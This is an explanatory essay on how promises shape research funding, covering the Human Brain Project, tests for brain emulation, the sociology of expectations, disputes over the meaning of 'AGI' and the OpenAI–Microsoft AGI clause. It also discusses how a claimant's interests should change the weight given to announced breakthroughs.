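In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his team could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project, the most expensive attempt at brain simulation, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more soon joined. They objected to its management and its narrow aims, especially after its leaders cut research on cognition. A mediator largely agreed with the critics. Markram lost control of the project, which turned to building shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. By the time it ended in September 2023 it had spent about €600 million. Nature's assessment that summer credited it with useful work, including detailed maps of brain regions,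 but it had not simulated a human brain. The project shows the risk of promising the last step of a roadmap before anyone has completed the first. It is weak evidence against emulation in general, because it abandoned that goal early and never had a wiring map to work from.

### How to recognise an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the 2008 roadmap in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but it would probably give a made-up answer if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out.

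Lifelike behaviour doesn't show whether a model works the way the brain does, so a test has to compare their internal workings. Researchers can switch a neuron on or off in a living animal and check whether the same change in the model has the same effects. Randi's measurements already provide thousands of such tests for the worm, as long as modellers don't also use them to build their models.

A model's performance should also depend on its wiring. If it performs just as well after someone shuffles its connections or replaces them with another species' wiring, the wiring map contributes nothing to that performance. Modellers should always run this comparison, along with one against a simple script. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its creators would have known their model was meaningless if they had not built it to be absurd, and these comparisons are the best answer available.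 A model should also cope with situations its makers never prepared it for, which the Beat Saber fly could not do.

The hardest test concerns individual memory. One laboratory could train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen at random for each fly, then preserve their brains. A second laboratory, without knowing which smell each fly had learned to avoid, would map each brain, run the emulation and see which smell it avoided. Guessing would give nine or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Success would show that the emulations had captured something about individual animals, not just their species. It would also be the first evidence that someone can read a memory from a preserved brain, which people who choose aldehyde preservation are counting on.

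## Studies of promises, funding and interests

Henry Markram won a large European budget by promising to simulate a human brain, which his project never did. Some sociologists study the effects of such promises, whether or not the technology ever works. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. This approach can't establish whether AGI or a cure for ageing is near, but it helps explain how a claim of progress gains support before anyone has checked it.

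### How a promise becomes an obligation

The central idea comes from Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argued that promises turn into requirements. Researchers tell funders what a technology could do. If the funders are convinced, the researchers get money and time to work before they have a product. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes this as a protected space. The researchers then have to show results, and the funders have to justify the expense. Rivals may join in for fear of being left behind.

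Van Lente and his co-authors, quoted in Nerlich (2017), call expectations "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. Moore's law is the standard example. Chip makers used it as a timetable, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected its competitors to do the same. This investment helped to keep the law true, though it could not have done so if smaller transistors had been physically impossible.

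Promises can also take the place of the promised progress. Pesch (2019) argues in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, its promoters tend to blame a lack of money, too many laws or an unprepared society. Few people then ask whether the original promise was credible, so the promoters can make another.

Brown and Michael studied how people remember earlier hopes and use those memories to argue about the next technology. Their case was the transplanting of animal organs into people. They compared documents from more than two decades, interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials, and held discussions with members of the public.

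Twenty years ago, transplanting animal organs into humans looked like a typical disappointment. But in January 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave a man a genetically modified pig's heart, and he lived for two months. A history of exaggerated promises is a reason to distrust the next predicted date, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

### A promise of machine intelligence

*Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, uses official records and interviews to trace an AI programme on which DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Robert Kahn, one of the programme's leaders, wanted to advance computing in general, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for visible military products. The plan therefore promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots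 and a system for managing naval battles.

The promise persuaded Congress to provide the money, but the vehicle then had to perform in public on a schedule. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly 3 kilometres an hour, and in 1987 it reached about 20 kilometres an hour. Roland and Shiman describe how preparing for demonstrations competed with the vehicle's other purpose, letting university researchers try out new ideas. DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s. The wider programme produced useful advances in computing but not machine intelligence.

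The records are good evidence that a promise can change what researchers do, because they date from the time and don't depend on anyone's memory. They can't show what would have happened without the promise. Kahn's broader research might have achieved more with the same money, or Congress might have refused to pay for it.

### Promises in transhumanism

K. Eric Drexler's promise of molecular manufacturing helped to raise money that went mostly to other people, as the historian W. Patrick McCray traces in *The Visioneers* (2013), using archives and interviews. Selin (2006) observes that nanotechnology had been full of futuristic promises and threats since people first used the word. Drexler did more than anyone to make the field famous, but when the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, chemists and materials scientists received most of the funds. In 2003 a bill in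 the House of Representatives called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law called for one of molecular self-assembly instead. The growing budgets were therefore a poor measure of progress towards Drexler's assemblers, because most of the money was spent on other research.

For his doctoral research, *The Techno-centred Imagination*, MacFarlane (2018) spent 24 months observing, interviewing and surveying advocates of human enhancement in the transhumanist movement at several locations. He found that they base their hopes on existing technology but extend them to technology that doesn't exist, which blurs the line between real and imagined futures. This lets people who think of themselves as strictly scientific draw motivation from something nobody has built. He aimed to explain why such visions last despite criticism and did not test whether they are true.

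For *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists about their expectations and investments, and engineers, scientists and innovators to find out whether transhumanist ideas affected their work. She argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for people with different aims to work together under one name, but that this flexibility also splits the movement. Interviews are a good way to learn what people believe influenced them, but a poor way to measure how much money or research would have gone elsewhere without the movement.

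### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how speculation starts to pass for fact in arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for action now. For example, someone might say that if brain implants make healthy people far more intelligent, society must decide who will be allowed to have them. The first half is only a supposition, but by the second half the implants seem to be on their way, and anyone who doubts them appears to be avoiding a serious ethical question. Nordmann objected that such arguments take ethicists' limited time away from technologies that already affect people.

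Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that it can be right to think about unlikely developments if enough is at stake, and that nobody can decide which possibilities deserve attention without first speculating about them a little. Roache worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which existed to study such possibilities. Armin Grunwald, who advised the German parliament on technology, accepted part of the criticism in 2010. But he defended speculation as a way to explore what a new technology might mean and how plausible the claims about it are.

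Both replies are right about foresight in general, but they don't justify treating a possibility as a fact, which is the step Nordmann objected to. An argument can avoid this by including the probability in its conclusion. Aubrey de Grey has often said that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, so bringing a cure forward by one day would save that many lives. If a grant has one chance in a thousand of doing so, its expected benefit is 100 lives, which may still justify the grant, but quoting the full 100,000 assumes the grant will succeed.

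### Does "AGI" mean anything?

Hanna and Bender make a similar complaint about AGI. They argue that the term refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive, and that its vagueness helps people raise money with it. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested that AI's carbon emissions are not a worry because AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge American investment in data centres, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

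These examples show that people use the promise of AGI to argue for money and against regulation. That argument can fail, as it did when the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The examples don't show that the term "AGI" is meaningless, since politicians can also misuse meaningful words such as "security".

The best defence of the term "AGI" is that it marks a real difference between machines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that a system can be general without being very intelligent. The first large language models could barely write, yet they were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He and Peter Norvig argued on these grounds in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues also adopted the term years before investors took an interest.

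That defence succeeds against the claim that AGI means nothing, but it helps the companies less. The word can describe both the clumsy chatbots of a few years ago and a machine that outperforms people at most work, so an investor can't learn from it what has been achieved. Hanna and Bender's criticism is strongest when a company uses the wide meaning to declare success and the narrow one to describe the benefits.

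### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also affected a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license Microsoft some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI later explained, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that its board would decide when it had reached AGI and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

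*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from year to year. The reported $100 billion test for AGI came from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. That sum was roughly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. It is a sensible point at which to end a deal with investors, but it has little to do with intelligence, since very profitable software could pass the test without being general.

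In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms, under which its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit (OpenAI, 2026).

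| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licences covered a new system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | When OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to secret research methods would end |
| Since April 2026 | The announced terms name nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

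Access to the research methods would have ended in 2030 even without a declaration. Microsoft's licence for models and products already ran until 2032 and included systems built after AGI, so the companies had made a declaration less important before they removed the clause. The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, as did The Verge.

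Under the first arrangement, the organisation that stood to gain from a declaration also judged whether to make it. The independent panel was an improvement, but such a panel is much less useful if outsiders can't check who is on it or what rule it applies. The companies did not publish the contractual definition, and Siegler asked who would be on the panel and how its members could apply a concept that nobody had managed to define.

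Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) ("In fact, AGI won't arrive the way we imagine") points out that Greg Brockman made his claim about AGI four months after the April change. A formal declaration in March would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments, but by September a declaration had no known effect on them. A critic can say that this made the claim easier to make, while a defender can say that it gave Brockman one less reason to exaggerate, although OpenAI still had a product to sell.

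### What a stake in the answer proves

A claim isn't false just because the person making it has an interest in it. In a February 2025 podcast, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of a company declaring its own AGI milestone, according to The Decoder. Microsoft could have lost valuable rights at the time if OpenAI had declared AGI, but his objection was still a good one.

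Interests affect what people report. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that medical studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device reported favourable results 27% more often than others. Most sponsored results could still be correct, but each deserves somewhat less weight.

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much less. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has reached some goal, and it then announces that it has.

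| Laboratory | Chance it would announce a real success | Chance it would announce success wrongly | Probability of success after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with little to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| With much to gain | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Would announce success in any case | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last column is the chance of a true announcement divided by the chance of any announcement. For the second laboratory, it is (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 32%. A strong interest can make an announcement worthless as evidence, but the probability then stays at 20% rather than falling below it. The same calculation applies to a critic who would deny success whatever happened.

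Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book at the end of their article, and scientists who oppose a large project may be competing for its budget. Warnings, like promises, can attract attention. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media.

A dispute about ageing drugs shows how to judge research despite such interests. In 2008 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid about $720 million for Sirtris, which was developing drugs related to resveratrol, a substance in red wine. Sirtris believed that these drugs activated an enzyme that slows ageing. Two years later, researchers at Pfizer, a rival company, reported that the drugs did not activate the enzyme directly and that the original test was misleading. David Sinclair, a co-founder of Sirtris, responded in 2013 with evidence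 that the drugs could activate it under certain conditions. Both sides had a commercial interest, so comparing their interests could not settle the dispute. The more useful result for patients came from the publicly funded Interventions Testing Program, which reported in 2011 that resveratrol did not lengthen the lives of normally fed mice.

### Signs an outsider can check

People without specialist knowledge can't repeat such experiments, but they can check how an organisation treats its own claims.

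- **It fixes its targets in advance.** A date is not enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that they will "define what that means" at that point. They could then choose a definition that fits whatever they have built.
- **It publishes its failures.** Many medical trials appear in a public register before they start, so outsiders can notice when results are missing. AI companies have no comparable register for benchmark runs, which makes selective reporting hard to detect. An organisation's report of its own failure also deserves more trust than its report of a success, since it had a reason to keep quiet. The LEV Foundation's admission that its mouse study missed the target is an example.
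- **Outsiders have repeated the result.** They should use their own animals, tasks or software, because a second test with the same faulty method will repeat the same mistake. A rival is a good choice for this if it publishes its data, as it has every reason to look for errors.
- **Independent evaluators have real access.** It matters who chose and paid them, what they could examine, and whether the organisation could delay or remove their findings. METR's assessment of Anthropic is easier to judge because METR disclosed how much of its evidence the company had removed.

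Some of these signs are difficult to provide. A small laboratory may be unable to pay for a second team, and a company may have good security reasons to keep its methods secret. Outsiders can accept these reasons, but the claim remains unconfirmed until someone independent can test it. Writing down a target takes almost no effort, so a laboratory that refuses to do so has a much weaker excuse.
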